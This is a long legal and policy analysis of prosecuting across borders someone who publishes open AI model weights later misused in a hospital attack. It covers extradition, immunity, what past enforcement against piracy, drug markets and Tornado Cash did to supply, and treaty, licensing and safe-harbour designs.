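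Cloud providers matter most for the largest models. Just Security's article warns that an Entity List designation would oblige American cloud companies and model platforms to check their ties to a listed developer, and that full financial sanctions would disrupt hosting, payments and licences. It also discusses American firms that have already built products on Chinese weights. Such a firm has a licence from the sanctioned company but may owe it nothing and have no contact with it. Treasury officials would probably have to write an exemption before anyone knew whether the firm's product was legal.

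Orders to hosts can also supply evidence. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Since August 2026, prosecutors in most EU states have been able to demand records directly from a provider serving the EU, normally within ten days. If B's host came under either law, D might obtain the download logs long before it had Lin in custody. The model would still be available on Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

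### Blocking statutes and retaliation

A blocking statute can force a company to break one country's law or another's. The EU's blocking regulation of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the European Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned partner without giving reasons, but must prove that sanctions were not the reason if the evidence suggests that they were. The regulation covers only the laws in its annex, which does not include the Entity List or American chip controls. Unless the EU adds those rules to the annex, a European host could delete Moonshot's weights at the American government's request without violating the regulation.

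China's rules are broader. Regulations issued in January 2021 let the Commerce Ministry order people in China not to comply with a foreign measure it considers unjustified, and let a Chinese company sue anyone whose compliance caused it a loss. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 allows similar suits over discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. These laws matter more to Amazon or Microsoft, which do business in China, than to a host with no assets there. China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations from giving foreign courts or police data stored in China without official approval, so if A had such a law, Lin's employer could not lawfully give D Lin's emails without A's approval.

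Governments also retaliate by means other than blocking laws. Nine days after Canada arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and released them the day she went home. In January 2019 the US State Department warned travellers that China was preventing some American citizens from leaving, sometimes to force a relative to return (Fleishman, 2019). Trade measures have become more common. In June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list after Washington expanded a list of alleged Chinese military companies (*China adds 10 US entities to export control list*, 2026). Concern about friction also delayed the DeepSeek listing, and *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quotes experts who welcomed the delay as a sign of more stable relations. If A were a powerful state, D would have to consider what might happen to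 its citizens in A.

### Lin at home and abroad

While Lin stays home in A, A may refuse to surrender its nationals, the release may be lawful there, and A may treat the upload as a matter for its own courts because Lin acted on its territory. D can still freeze Lin's property in D and, if its law allows, convict Lin in absentia. Staying home gives little protection if A extradites its citizens and punishes such releases, as it might after adopting a licensing law like D's.

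Lin would be at greater risk of arrest in State F, an ally of D. D can circulate a red notice through Interpol, the international police organisation. A red notice is a request, not a warrant, but many countries will detain a person on the basis of one while they wait for the formal extradition papers. F has no reason to protect a citizen of A, Lin did not act on its territory, and its judges might disregard that the release was lawful in A. Lin could still contest extradition on human rights grounds and argue that the facts show no crime under F's law. The case would probably take months or years, and Lin would remain in F during that time.

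Immunity becomes an issue if Lin worked for A's government, for example in a state laboratory. Ordinary officials have immunity for acts they performed for the state, even after they leave office. Lin would not have the broader immunity that protects serving presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers from all foreign prosecution. The immunity for official acts belongs to A, which can waive it. A might hesitate to claim it, because calling the release an official act would make A responsible for it.

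Courts have often rejected claims of immunity when the official acted on foreign soil. In 2011 the High Court in London allowed the extradition to Germany of Bat Khurts, a Mongolian security official accused of taking part in a kidnapping there. Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, had never been to the United States when Belgium arrested him in 2018 and extradited him. An American jury convicted him of trying to steal aviation secrets, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. Lin would have a better argument than either man, because the release was open, took place in A and broke no law there. States disagree about how far immunity extends in such a case, and a judge in F would probably ask F's foreign ministry for its view.

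Employees of state-owned companies would find it harder to claim immunity. In *Halkbank v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not protect a state-owned Turkish bank from criminal charges, and an appeals court later found that the bank had no common-law immunity either. Employees of private developers such as Moonshot would not normally have a claim to immunity, even if their government encouraged the release.

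| Lin's situation | Main protections | What D can still do |
|---|---|---|
| At home in A | Refusal to extradite nationals; double criminality; the upload took place in A | Indict, convict in absentia, freeze assets, act against the host |
| Visiting F, D's ally | Human rights; F's own test of double criminality | Ask F for arrest and extradition |
| Visiting D | The defences at trial | Arrest Lin at the airport |
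| Employee of A's government, abroad | A possible claim to immunity, if A makes it | Argue that the act was not official or that an exception applies |

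## What past enforcement did to supply

Convicting Lin could reduce the supply of dangerous models if hosts removed their copies, would-be users gave up instead of switching to something similar, or developers published less for fear of being convicted too. It would not delete the weights from anyone's computer. Economists and criminologists have studied how earlier enforcement affected film piracy, drug markets and privacy software. They measured users' reactions fairly well but learned much less about suppliers and very little about software developers.

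### Film sites

When American authorities closed Megaupload in January 2012, about 25 petabytes of files went offline within days because the company kept them on servers it controlled. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) tested whether Megaupload's users then started paying for films. Three major studios gave them weekly figures for digital sales and rentals in 12 countries. If the closure had an effect, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular. Nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its streaming site in December 2011, compared with under 2% in the United States.

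Sales did rise more in countries like Spain. Danaher and Smith calculated that the studios' digital revenue over the next 18 weeks was 6.5% to 8.5% higher than it would otherwise have been. They found no such pattern a year later, so the time of year does not explain the increase. But the extra sales were few compared with the number of people who had used Megaupload, and the data do not show what the other users did.

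Megaupload's closure affected cinemas differently. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) compares films that were available on Megaupload's streaming site with films that were not, using a sample of 308 films in 14 countries. The available films did worse on average after the closure. Films that opened on many screens gained, while films that opened on few lost, perhaps because pirates had been recommending them to friends. Because the estimates are very imprecise, the economists prefer the cautious ends of their ranges, a gain of 47% for wide releases and a loss of 4% for narrow ones. They also report that Fileserve, a popular rival of Megaupload, stopped people from downloading files that others had uploaded. Fileserve's owners had not been arrested or had their servers seized, but they changed the service because they expected to be next.

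The closure of the German streaming site kino.to in June 2011 provides better evidence about users. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used the browsing records of 20,000 people, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Hardly anyone outside the German-speaking countries used kino.to, so the other three groups served as a comparison for what Germans might have done without the closure.

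Before the police acted, kino.to had 79% of the German market for pirate streaming. Its users' visits to pirate sites then fell by about 27%, though they would have fallen by roughly 79% if those users had stopped pirating. Across the whole German sample, visits fell by 4.5%, and paid viewing did not clearly increase.

Kino.to was easy to replace because it mostly linked to films on other companies' servers, which stayed online. A new site, kinoX.to, opened about four weeks after the raid and immediately took a fifth of the traffic. Within two months it had about a third, an older rival had another third, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Police would have had to close several sites to have the same effect again, at least during the six months the data cover.

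Publicity also brought in new users. People who had never visited kino.to but read a news article about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. The estimate is based on only 100 people, so the true figure could be quite different. Coverage may have discouraged other people. Peukert and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Germans who thought it legal to watch films through such sites fell from 24% in 2010 to 12% in 2012.

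### Drug markets

In November 2014 police in Europe and the United States closed several darknet markets in Operation Onymous. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) examined five large markets, three of which police closed. It used market pages that an independent researcher had been saving since early 2014, covering 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it.

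The number of active dealers dropped, then nearly recovered within about a month. Sales, which Décary-Hétu and Giommoni estimated from customer reviews, fell for around two months and then rose well above their earlier level. Prices did not go up. Because the saved pages had gaps, including some weeks with no data, the researchers compared trends and did not run formal statistical tests.

The study found that just 6% of dealers who had sold only on the closed markets appeared on the two surviving markets within four weeks, and 8% within twelve. By comparison, about 80% of dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets were still active after twelve weeks. This difference looks like strong deterrence, but dealers who reopened under a new name, moved to a smaller market or went back to the street would also look as if they had quit.

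In a new tactic, police took AlphaBay offline in July 2017 without announcing it, and many of its users moved to Hansa, a smaller market that Dutch police were secretly running. The police collected messages and addresses for 27 days before closing Hansa too. In *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), van Wegberg and Verburgh matched usernames and encryption keys to trace the 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next refuge, in July and August 2017.

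| Where the new sellers came from | Share of 220 |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay | 50% |
| Hansa | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
| No traceable history | 40% |

Two-thirds of the traceable sellers had changed neither their username nor their key. After police revealed that they had been running Hansa, arrivals from AlphaBay levelled off while the number of sellers without a history kept growing. Van Wegberg and Verburgh infer that the operation frightened many sellers into abandoning their old identities and the reputations that had brought in customers. That is plausible, but Hansa had been much smaller than AlphaBay, so few of Dream Market's new sellers would have come from it in any case. Some of the sellers without a history may also have been beginners.

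Sellers have since become quicker at moving without losing their customers. When the market Archetyp went offline in June 2025, sellers were back on forums within hours, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. They posted cryptographically signed messages to prove that the new accounts were theirs.

### Release groups and software authors

Enforcement that deters an author prevents the next work, while a seller who moves to another market keeps selling. In piracy, the closest parallel to an author is the release group that makes the first pirate copy of a film or game. In 2014, Décary-Hétu studied several international police operations against these groups and found no significant change in the number of active groups or the number of files they released.

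In August 2020, police raided the private servers that release groups used to distribute their files. The number of new releases fell for at least a few days, starting as soon as rumours of the raids spread, and the operators of many other servers shut them down as a precaution (TorrentFreak's *Scene Bust Triggered Historic Drop in Pirate Releases* (2020)). A count made a week after a raid cannot show whether people have quit or are waiting to resume.

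The sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022 are the best test involving published code, since nobody could switch off its main pools. In a 2024 staff report, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found an immediate and lasting fall in the volume of transactions and the variety of users. The pools kept working. Some of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's blocks left out transactions involving Tornado Cash, but others accepted them.

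These figures cannot isolate the effect of the sanctions, because the project's website went offline and Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in the same week as the sanctions. They also don't measure whether programmers stopped writing privacy software. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted a copy of the project's code on GitHub for teaching and research before GitHub restored the original. In 2023 a group including Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, responded with a changed design, proposing a mixer that would let honest users prove that their money did not come from known thefts.

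| Enforcement | Copies removed | Users who moved | Suppliers deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload | The company's own files; copies elsewhere not counted | Not traced; some began to pay for films | One rival restricted downloads; no systematic measurement |
| kino.to | Links only; most films stayed online | Measured from browsing records | Not measured, but a new site opened within weeks |
| Operation Onymous | Listings on three markets | Dealers traced by name | Unclear, because a dealer with a new name looks like one who quit |
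| AlphaBay and Hansa | Both markets | New sellers on one other market | Unclear for the same reason |
| Tornado Cash | Source code, briefly; the pools stayed | Use fell; moves to other mixers not measured | Not measured |

### What followed the June 2026 directive

Competitors quickly offered substitutes after a June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw two closed models. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three announcements that followed. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it, and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open model Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as offering advanced capability without the risk of export controls.

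Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. That is easy to believe of the advertising. But training a model takes time, so the order could have affected when Z.ai released its model and how it marketed it, but not whether the model existed. Governments had also begun to build on Chinese weights before June. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both use Qwen.

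Usage figures show the same longer trend. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The second figure leaves out less popular models, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the rise is too large for that to explain. OpenRouter's customers are also people who like to compare models and prices. Its figures miss anyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or who runs a model on their own computer, as the stranger in the Lin case might.

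This evidence suggests that when a government cuts off one supplier, customers can find another almost immediately, possibly a publisher of open weights. It does not show how publishers react to a prosecution, since the order concerned access to closed models.

### How much a substitute would cost an attacker

Whether switching matters depends on how good the substitutes are. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the measure. According to Uren, the institute compared Chinese open models released in mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The comparison excluded Kimi K3, which Uren considered a significant advance over the April models.

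Raschka's calculation for December 2026 put the best American open model 84 days behind the best Chinese one. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing, the best open model available to attackers would have been roughly 84 days further behind, or not as far if a developer elsewhere had a model in between. Stopping only Moonshot would have set attackers back less, because other Chinese companies publish strong models. The loss would grow over time if the remaining publishers improved more slowly.

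That is a modest delay for the stranger, who only needed a model good enough for a ransomware attack. The same delay could matter more for an ability that only the newest model has. If a release were the first open model able to find serious flaws in hospital software on its own, a three-month delay would give the hospital time to look for those flaws with closed models.

### Copies that need no operator

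The findings about removal apply poorly to model weights. Megaupload's files disappeared because one company stored them, whereas a popular model is already on thousands of computers when an investigation begins. Deleting Lin's page in B would resemble the closure of kino.to, which removed the links but not the films. A downloaded model is even harder to suppress than a pirate site or a drug market. A dealer has to restock and a film site has to add new films, but the stranger can keep using the same file for years.

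The findings about users carry over better, but they are less reassuring for D than for the film studios. Enforcement mostly discouraged casual users. In the kino.to study, people who had already used other pirate sites switched to alternatives more readily than people who had used only kino.to. A studio benefits when a casual viewer gives up on piracy, because that viewer might buy a ticket instead. D is worried about a few determined criminals, who are the most likely to keep a copy of the model or look for another one. They might also learn from D's prosecution which model to look for.

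The largest models are a partial exception, because few people can run one without renting servers. Cloud companies have a role similar to that of the Tornado Cash website. Pressure on them could reduce use without removing any copies, though a criminal with access to stolen computers or a server in an uncooperative country would avoid it.

### The next release

Prosecution could still affect what developers publish next, and the supply of new weights may be easier to influence than that of pirate films or drugs. Anyone with modest skills could open a site like kinoX.to by collecting links, but only a few well-known organisations can afford to train a leading model. If one of them stopped publishing, no newcomer would replace it in four weeks.

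A company with customers, staff or bank accounts in D would take the threat of prosecution seriously, as Fileserve did in 2012, but a Chinese company whose government shields its employees from arrest abroad would have less to fear. Universities, small companies and individuals like Lin are the most vulnerable because they cannot easily pay for years of legal defence, yet they rarely train the most dangerous models. A prosecution could therefore remove many harmless releases and few dangerous ones.

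Publishers might also keep releasing models but filter attack material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or hold back the weights for a few months while hospitals and software companies fixed flaws. Either response would help D. They might instead publish anonymously. A company that did so would miss out on the reputation that is a large part of the reward for releasing a model. Drug sellers disliked starting again for the same reason. Someone who only fine-tunes an existing model, like the stranger, has much less to lose by staying anonymous, so the threat would probably influence original developers more than the people who remove safeguards.

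Deterrence would also leave lawful users worse off. Aguiar and colleagues estimate the loss to German viewers from the closure of kino.to at €1.2 million to €36.7 million a week, with no visible gain for film companies. Those viewers were mostly watching unlicensed films, whereas most people who download a general-purpose model do nothing wrong.

It would be hard to measure whether a prosecution had deterred anyone. A researcher would have to compare how often developers exposed to D's courts published models before and after the case, and do the same for developers beyond those courts' reach. Only a few companies release leading open models, some of them about twice a year, and they delay releases for many reasons, including chip shortages. A single missing model would therefore not show deterrence, and the effect would be noticeable only if several developers changed their release practices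 at once.

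## What cross-border prosecution means for global governance of open weights

If State D convicted Lin, every other state with a claim to jurisdiction over the same upload would have an example to follow, and international law does not say whose claim comes first. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) describes a similar situation in the regulation of global business, where many states hold valid claims, none has priority, and in practice a few powerful countries set the rules. Criminal law could spread that power more widely, because any state with a busy international airport can arrest someone changing planes, whereas a trade restriction hurts most when it comes from a large market.

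### The strictest law on the route

A publisher who travels has to obey the strictest law in any country they might visit. Suppose State A allows the release of models trained with up to 10^27 operations, D sets the limit at 10^26, and D's ally F sets it at 10^25. Lin could lawfully publish a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations under the laws of A and D, yet risk arrest on a layover in F. The ban on retroactive punishment protects past releases from new laws, but each new version has to comply with the laws in force when it is uploaded. A company also has to consider the laws of every country its engineers might visit, including on holiday.

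Most states would never bring such a case, but Lin cannot know in advance which ones would. Publishers could also face conflicting obligations. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed that American AI companies commit to publishing weights on a predictable schedule in exchange for relief from antitrust law. If D had made such releases a crime, an executive of a company that had made this commitment would have to break it or commit an offence in D.

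States have ranked overlapping claims to prosecute before. Under the 1951 agreement on NATO forces stationed in one another's countries, a soldier's own state has the first claim over acts done on official duty, and the host state has it for most other crimes. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors cooperate, starts by favoring the country where most of the crime or most of the loss occurred. That guideline favors D in Lin's case, but it would not single out a country if criminals had used the same weights in forty attacks in thirty countries.

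A rule that gave priority to the publisher's home state would be easier to apply. D could act only if A failed to, much as the International Criminal Court can act only when national courts fail to. But A and D could disagree about what counts as failure. If A examined the release and found it lawful, A would say it had dealt with the case, while D would say A had refused to act.

### Reciprocity

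D's government also has researchers who travel. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) warns that China and Russia are rapidly expanding their own use of laws that reach abroad. In 2020, for example, Hong Kong reportedly issued arrest warrants for six democracy activists overseas, including an American citizen. In 2023, Russia indicted the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and a judge who had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin.

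Other governments could copy D's prosecution of Lin without sharing D's concern about hacking. One could decide that a model threatens public order because it insults a religion or discusses a separatist movement, and punish its release under a statute structured like D's. D could answer that nearly every country punishes attacks on hospitals. That is a good answer if D charged Lin with complicity in the attack, but a poor one if the charge was releasing a model above a threshold that D alone had chosen.

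Restraint by D would not stop a hostile government, since Hong Kong needed no foreign precedent to issue its warrants. D's restraint would matter more to courts and ministers in countries like F, who have to decide whether to hand over one of D's citizens.

### The dispute over acting alone

Dodge's *Extraterritoriality and Conflict of Laws Theory* (1998) makes the best-known argument for applying national law abroad without waiting for agreement. It mainly concerns American courts and statutes such as antitrust law. A country whose companies run an export cartel collects the profits while foreign customers pay the higher prices, so its government has little reason to intervene. If no other state may act, there will be too little regulation. Dodge adds that unilateral action promotes negotiation in the long run because it gives governments that dislike it a reason to bargain.

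In *Cooperative national regulation to secure transnational public goods*, a reply to Krisch, Roger O'Keefe (2022) accepts that some economically powerful states try to decide alone how certain cross-border business is done. But O'Keefe argues that the same law of jurisdiction also supports cooperation, above all through treaties that oblige their parties to take jurisdiction over agreed matters. O'Keefe thinks governments need the political will to use these tools further, and that the law itself does not need fundamental change. On this view, the model for dangerous weights would be the hijacking convention, and a lone prosecution in D would have much less support.

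Chimni (2021), one of the critics, connects the rules of jurisdiction to the growth of the modern state, capitalism and imperialism in *The international law of jurisdiction*. Colonial powers legislated directly for their colonies and obtained treaties that exempted their citizens from local courts in countries such as China and the Ottoman Empire. Chimni argues that rich states have continued to spread their legal rules by other means since decolonisation, reducing the "policy and legal space" of the Global South.

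Criddle grounds the objection in the legal right to self-determination. Each people is entitled to decide the laws that govern it, so a state violates that right when it imposes rules on a foreign people that has not accepted them. Some foreign prosecutions would still be allowed. A state may apply its laws to its own citizens abroad if they keep their political rights at home, and it may enforce norms that the other people has already accepted, for example by joining a treaty.

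Criddle also disputes that powerful states act for everyone's benefit when they legislate for the world. Such laws assume a consensus about the right rule that often does not exist, and they may distribute the benefits unfairly. Critics of the EU's data protection law, for instance, say that it keeps African companies out of digital markets. Criddle's position remains a minority one, as few international lawyers doubt that states have broad power to regulate conduct abroad.

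The history of foreign bribery law gives Dodge's prediction about negotiation some support. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American businesses complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes, and in 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed a treaty requiring them to adopt similar laws. But the original American law applied mainly to American companies and to others that sold securities in the United States, so Congress was restricting its own businesses first, the opposite of what D would be doing to Lin.

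The EU's attempt to charge airlines for emissions is a closer parallel. From 2012 the scheme was meant to cover flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. The United States, China, India and Russia protested, and Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to comply. The EU suspended the scheme for intercontinental flights. In 2016 the UN's aviation agency agreed on a global system that requires less of airlines.

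In antitrust, Dodge's field, the results are mixed. American enforcement led to cooperation agreements with several governments, though Criddle doubts that weaker states accepted them freely. Talks on a worldwide competition treaty collapsed in 2003, almost sixty years after American courts began applying their antitrust law to foreign cartels. If a treaty on open weights took even half as long, the models now in dispute would be out of use before it was signed.

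### A release with worldwide risk

At first, Dodge's argument about underregulation fits the release of a dangerous model well. Suppose a release would cause expected harm of 1,000 worldwide and bring benefits of 600, of which 100 go to the publisher's country. If that country has 2% of the world's population and suffers 2% of the harm, it gains 100 and loses 20. Its government would allow the release even though it leaves the world 400 worse off.

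Open weights differ from a cartel in that foreigners also receive much of the benefit. If the total benefit were 3,000 and the harm still 1,000, the world would gain 2,000 from the release. A state whose hospitals ran old software might still expect to lose 60 and gain 50, and would therefore ban the release. If that state could deter publishers everywhere, people in other countries would lose a useful model because of its hospitals' old software. They would have had no vote on the ban, as Chimni and Criddle would point out. Many would live in countries that cannot afford to train such a model.

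The critics' argument has a gap, though, because the people of D had no vote on A's decision to permit the release. Criddle answers that D should turn to A's government. Customary international law forbids a state to let its territory be used for activities that cause significant harm abroad. The state must exercise due diligence, which includes passing and enforcing suitable laws and consulting the countries likely to be harmed. If A fails to do this, D may respond with countermeasures, temporarily suspending some of its own obligations towards A.

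This argument is stronger against C than against A. The stranger attacked D from C, and cyberattacks are a standard example of harm that a state must try to prevent. A only allowed someone to publish a file that had many lawful uses, and D would have to prove that A should have foreseen significant harm. Criddle concedes that acting alone is most defensible when another state is unwilling or unable to curb such harm, but doubts that acting alone deters cyberattacks. American prosecutors have charged dozens of Chinese and Russian nationals for hacking but arrested few of them.

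Publishers would probably be easier to deter than the hackers in those cases, but the threat of prosecution would most affect people who had acted openly and often lawfully.

The self-determination argument seems persuasive against an offence of releasing weights that D created alone. It has less force against a charge of complicity in hacking, because A presumably punishes hacking too. Even then, D should apply a mental standard that A has accepted. If A had accepted only the Budapest Convention's standard of intent, D would be applying a rule that A never agreed to if it convicted Lin for merely accepting a risk.

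### Four designs

No international treaty makes it a crime to publish model weights. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to protect human rights and provide remedies, but it creates no offences. Russia's and China's submissions on a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention come closer to proposing criminal offences, but neither would clearly cover a lawful release by someone like Lin.

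States could begin by agreeing on a crime, such as knowingly publishing a model that had failed an agreed safety test, and promising to prosecute or extradite any suspect they found. Such a treaty can take effect quickly. The 1970 hijacking convention came into force within a year, at a time when hijackings were frequent. But hijacking was easy to define and had no lawful industry behind it. A treaty also does not bind a state that stays out of it, so such a state could remain a refuge. The UN Security Council can sometimes close such gaps. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every state to adopt laws against helping non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Either the United States or China could veto a similar order about AI.

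Under a licensing system, A would examine Lin's model and other states would agree not to prosecute a release that A had approved. The Chicago Convention of 1944 takes this approach to aviation, requiring countries to recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. Licensing respects self-determination better than prosecution by D, since Lin's own government makes the decision, and it also solves the layover problem.

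International licensing of open-weight models would be hard to enforce across borders. If a country's safety checks are poor, others can refuse to let its aircraft land, but they cannot keep out a model that anyone can download. Publishers might also move to the country with the loosest rules, as shipowners do when they register ships under flags of convenience. Other states would have little reason to treat an automatic licence, like the one in China's draft controls, as proof of safety.

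A safe harbour is a legal promise not to pursue people who meet a stated condition. The Manhattan Institute's version would cover American companies that cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. Those companies would release each open-weight model only after it passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal aims to give developers a dependable American alternative to models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. It would not protect anyone from prosecution over misuse, and it would have no effect in D.

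D could adapt the idea by promising not to prosecute any publisher, foreign or domestic, whose model had passed such an evaluation before release. Unlike with a treaty, Lin could qualify even if A's government refused to cooperate. The promise would also reward safety tests, which now mainly give prosecutors evidence. The evaluators would have to test the model with its refusals trained away, since criminals will use it in that form. Small publishers might not be able to afford the evaluation. But A's government could still use a blocking statute or a data law to forbid Lin to send D's evaluators anything.

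The last design restricts the companies that host models or rent out computing power, instead of the publisher. Nobody risks prison for an act that was lawful at home, and each state regulates businesses on its own territory. Criddle recommends territorial rules of this kind, but warns that a state with a very large market can use them to dictate standards to everyone else. This warning is especially relevant to computing power, because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips.

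| Design | Whom it binds | If State A refuses to join | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed crime, with a duty to prosecute or extradite | Publishers found in any member state | Lin is safe only at home and in other states outside the treaty | States must agree on a definition of a dangerous model |
| Home-state licence that others recognise | Publishers in member states, and foreign prosecutors | D remains free to prosecute, but cannot keep the model out | Publishers may choose the most lenient country |
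| Safe harbour from prosecution | D's own prosecutors | Lin can still qualify, unless A forbids it | Testing is expensive, and other states may ignore the result |
| Limits on hosts and computing power | Companies on the territory of participating states | Users turn to hosts and chips in A | Little effect on small models; favours states that control chips |

The second and third designs could be combined. States that recognised one another's licences could also let publishers from other countries qualify individually by passing the same evaluation. Once enough countries had joined, they could create a narrow crime of deliberately evading the system. This would raise fewer objections than a prosecution by D alone, because the publisher's own state would usually have agreed to the law.

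### The diplomacy of 2026

Official proposals in 2026 concentrated on testing and oversight. On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres, whose term ends in December, said governments were too often "playing catch-up". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that the framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

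The next day Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems, and cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as industries whose makers governments had held to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Governments regulate those industries mainly by approving products before use and inspecting them afterwards, so the comparison favours licensing over prosecution. However, open weights are hard to inspect once strangers have copied and altered them.

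The Barbados summit also showed why a treaty that punished releases would meet resistance. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors for countries without enough computing power. A government seeking processors would have an obvious use for free weights to run on them, and would want to know who would decide which models were too dangerous.

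Earlier in November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States and China, whose developers matter most to open weights, did not sign.

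In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). For open weights, the incident channel may be more useful than a general statement about guardrails. If American officials used it to report that criminals were attacking hospitals with a Chinese model, and Beijing told the developer, the developer could not publish the next version and then claim it had not been warned.

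China has also built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July. Its founding members include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes its aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South. Guterres told the same conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

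These aims do not commit the members to any rule about releases, but they could use the organisation to agree to recognise one another's approvals. Xi's support for open source, and the spread of Chinese models that are free to download, suggest that such a system would be permissive. If the signatories of the Paris Call developed a stricter one, publishers could lawfully release a model in one group of countries and still risk arrest in the other. That would be better than 190 separate rules, since publishers could at least know which countries to avoid.

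### Releases backed by a government

All four designs assume that A's government would be willing to restrain a publisher if it had good reason. But sometimes the government wants the release, or publishes the model itself, as Rio de Janeiro's city government did. Other governments pay universities or companies to produce open models, or encourage open releases because they make users abroad depend on the country's technology.

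Whether one state can hold another responsible for a model's publication depends on how closely the other state was involved. International law treats the acts of a state's own organs as acts of the state, but private conduct counts only if the state directed or controlled it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan rebels merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them. A grant or a licence for a model would normally be much weaker evidence of control.

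| A's role in the release | Whose act it is | D's main option |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry or state laboratory publishes the weights | A's | A claim against A, since Lin may have immunity |
| A directs a company to publish them | A's, if D can prove it | A claim against A, and perhaps a charge against the company |
| A funds the project or grants a licence | The publisher's | A charge against Lin, which A would resent |
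| A merely permits the release | The publisher's | A charge against Lin; a claim against A only for lack of due diligence |

D would have a claim against A only if A had broken an international obligation. No treaty forbids a state to publish weights, so D would have to rely on the due diligence rule, and its countermeasures would be lawful only if A had in fact breached that rule. D could still retaliate in ways that are lawful regardless, such as refusing visas or cancelling purchases. A small country would hesitate to do this to China or the United States.

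Licensing works badly when the government that approves a release also wants it. Aviation regulation has the same gap, since the Chicago Convention does not cover military, customs or police aircraft. An independent evaluator like the one Guterres proposes would help only if governments let it examine their own models. A safe harbour offers no incentive to officials who do not expect to face trial.

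Advance notice might be easier to obtain. In 2001 the International Law Commission proposed that a state planning a hazardous activity should notify the countries at risk and wait up to six months for their response before authorising it. Those articles are not a binding treaty and cover only harm from physical consequences, but governments could adopt the same procedure for weights. A would give D's security agencies private access to the model, and D's hospitals could fix the flaws the model found before criminals had access to it. A would not have to admit liability. The main dispute would be over the length of the delay. The best open models were only about three months behind the closed ones at the end of 2026, so a government that waited six months might publish a model that its rivals had already overtaken.
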